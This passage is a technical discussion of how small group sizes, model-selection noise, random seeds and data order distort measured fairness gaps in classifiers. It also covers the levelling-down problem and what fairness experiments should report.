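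Labelling a small validation set may be a better option. Liu and colleagues cut the Waterbirds validation set from 1,199 images to 119 and still reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy. With about 60 images, worst-group accuracy fell to 76.0%. A set that small would contain about seven waterbirds on land, so one image would change the measured accuracy on that group by about 14 points.

### Sampling error in a small group

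Even the full test sets are too small to show modest effects on some groups. If a classifier's true accuracy on blond men is 50%, the standard error of its accuracy on the 180 in the CelebA test set is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 180) = 3.7 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval therefore extends about 7 points either way, far too wide to show a one-point effect of weight decay.

Comparing two classifiers on the same men is more precise, because only the men on whom they disagree affect the difference. If the classifiers disagree on 10% of the men, or 18 people, the standard error of the difference is √18/180, or 2.4 percentage points. That is still more than twice the effect. For a one-point difference to equal two standard errors, the test would need about 4,000 blond men.

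Noise also makes gaps look larger than they are, because a gap is never negative. Suppose a classifier is right about half of all blond men and half of all blond women, so the true equal-opportunity gap is zero. Across random test sets with 180 blond men and 2,480 blond women, the measured gap would still average about 3 points.

Choosing among many settings adds another error. If 50 settings are equally good but their validation results vary independently with a standard deviation of 3.7 points, the best result will be about 8 points too high on average. The developer therefore has to measure the chosen model's accuracy on new data, and may do better with a less noisy selection rule. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) found that with many groups, choosing by the average of the three lowest group accuracies gave better worst-group test accuracy than choosing by the single lowest. In one such comparison,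 even choosing by plain accuracy did slightly better. *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) likewise found that overall loss is often more reliable for tuning when data are scarce, but recommended tuning for the target measure when data are plentiful.

Models selected on validation data can fail on test data even when the groups are larger. Tan and colleagues sorted each fairness method's selected models by whether they helped or harmed each group compared with the ordinary classifier. The validation and test results agreed on all seven datasets for RandAugment, but only about half the time for the 12 other methods. Last-layer retraining seemed to help both groups on all seven datasets in validation, but on only two in testing.

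### Random seeds

Training the same network again with a different random seed can also change a group gap. In Idrissi and colleagues' best ordinary setting on CelebA, worst-group accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.7 points over five runs. The sampling error above happens to be the same size, but this standard deviation measures how much the networks differ on the same 180 men. With that much variation, reducing the standard error of a difference between two penalties to half a point would take about 110 runs of each.

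Qian and colleagues (2021) found in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* that fairness measures varied by up to 12.6% between runs with identical settings and seeds, because of differences in how software and hardware carry out the calculations.

In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) looked for the main source of the variation. They trained a small network 50 times to predict income from US census data and measured the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates between men and women. This average gap varied much more between runs than overall performance did. Its changes from one pass through the data to the next had a correlation of 0.94 between runs that saw the training examples in the same order but started from different weights, compared with 0.04 between runs that shared the starting weights but not the order.

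The last batches of training examples had the most influence, and predictions changed most often for high-earning women, the smallest group. The gap could therefore change a lot from one pass to the next, long after overall accuracy had settled. If a developer uses early stopping and chooses the pass with the smallest validation gap, that gap may be small by chance rather than because the amount of regularisation is better.

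Ganesh and colleagues also propose measuring the noise from the later passes of one run instead of from many runs, which takes less computation. The gaps over passes 100 to 300 of a single run had almost the same distribution as the final gaps of 200 separate runs. This method seems reasonable for a network whose accuracy has settled, but it would not work for one that stops after three passes.

They also suggest that regularisation can reduce the influence of data order, because the correlation between runs with the same order fell from 0.94 without dropout to 0.80 with 30% dropout. But dropout adds its own randomness, which would lower the correlation even if the gap varied as much as before.

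### Levelling down

Suppose a screening program finds 90% of cancers in men and 60% in women. A stronger penalty that lowers the rate for men to 60% and leaves the rate for women unchanged closes the equal-opportunity gap, but the program then misses 30 more of every 100 cancers in men and finds no more in women. A limit on the gap does not distinguish this outcome from raising the women's rate to 90%.

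*Leveling Down in Computer Vision* found that existing fairness methods for image classifiers often lowered accuracy for every group, and most of all for the best-off group. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that the field levels down in this way by default because it defines fairness as equality between groups, without considering how anyone's situation changes. They recommend setting a minimum acceptable rate for each group, such as finding at least 85% of cancers, so that a classifier can meet the requirement only by serving the worse-off group better.

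Tan and colleagues use a stricter condition, which they call fairness without harm. If R_a(h) is the expected loss of classifier h on group a, a fairer classifier must satisfy

R_a(h) ≤ R_a(h_ordinary) for every group a

This condition rules out levelling down, but almost any method can meet it if the ordinary classifier used for comparison is badly tuned. It also excludes a classifier that greatly helps the worse-off group but very slightly harms the other.

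Philosophers had this argument before machine learning. Derek Parfit's levelling-down objection is that if equality is good in itself, then harming the better-off must be good in one respect even when it helps nobody, which many people find absurd. Egalitarians such as Larry Temkin accept this conclusion because they think it is unfair for some people to be worse off than others through no fault of their own, and that removing the unfairness has some value even if nobody gains. But they can also think the harm matters far more, so both sides can reject the stronger penalty in the screening example. The two sides disagree when the better-off lose very little and the inequality shrinks a lot.

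The objection is also weaker when people compete for a fixed number of places. If a university wrongly admits fewer applicants from one group, other applicants get those places. Lower accuracy for the better-off group does not by itself give places to others, so one has to check who gains.

### What an experiment should report

A study that reports only the gap at one chosen penalty doesn't let readers apply a different selection rule or detect levelling down. They need each group's training and test errors, separately for each true label so that errors on positives and negatives cannot cancel. The table shows how to interpret the results as the penalty rises:

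| Small group, training error | Small group, test error | Large group, test error | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Any change | Less overfitting, to the small group's benefit |
| Stays at zero | Falls | Any change | The network still fits every example but generalises better |
| Rises | Rises | Falls or stays level | The penalty removes patterns that the small group needs |
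| Rises | Stays level or rises | Rises more | Levelling down |

The penalties should range from zero to a value strong enough to clearly worsen the fit, because the direction of the effect can change as the penalty grows. The learning rate, optimiser and stopping rule should stay the same throughout. The report should also give the number of people in each group and the results for every seed.

Using the same data orders for every penalty could make the comparison much more precise. Ganesh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between runs with the same settings. If the correlation were as high between runs with different penalties, the random part of the difference in the gap would shrink by about three quarters, but it may be lower. With four groups, five penalties and five seeds, there are 200 training and test errors, few enough to publish in a small file.
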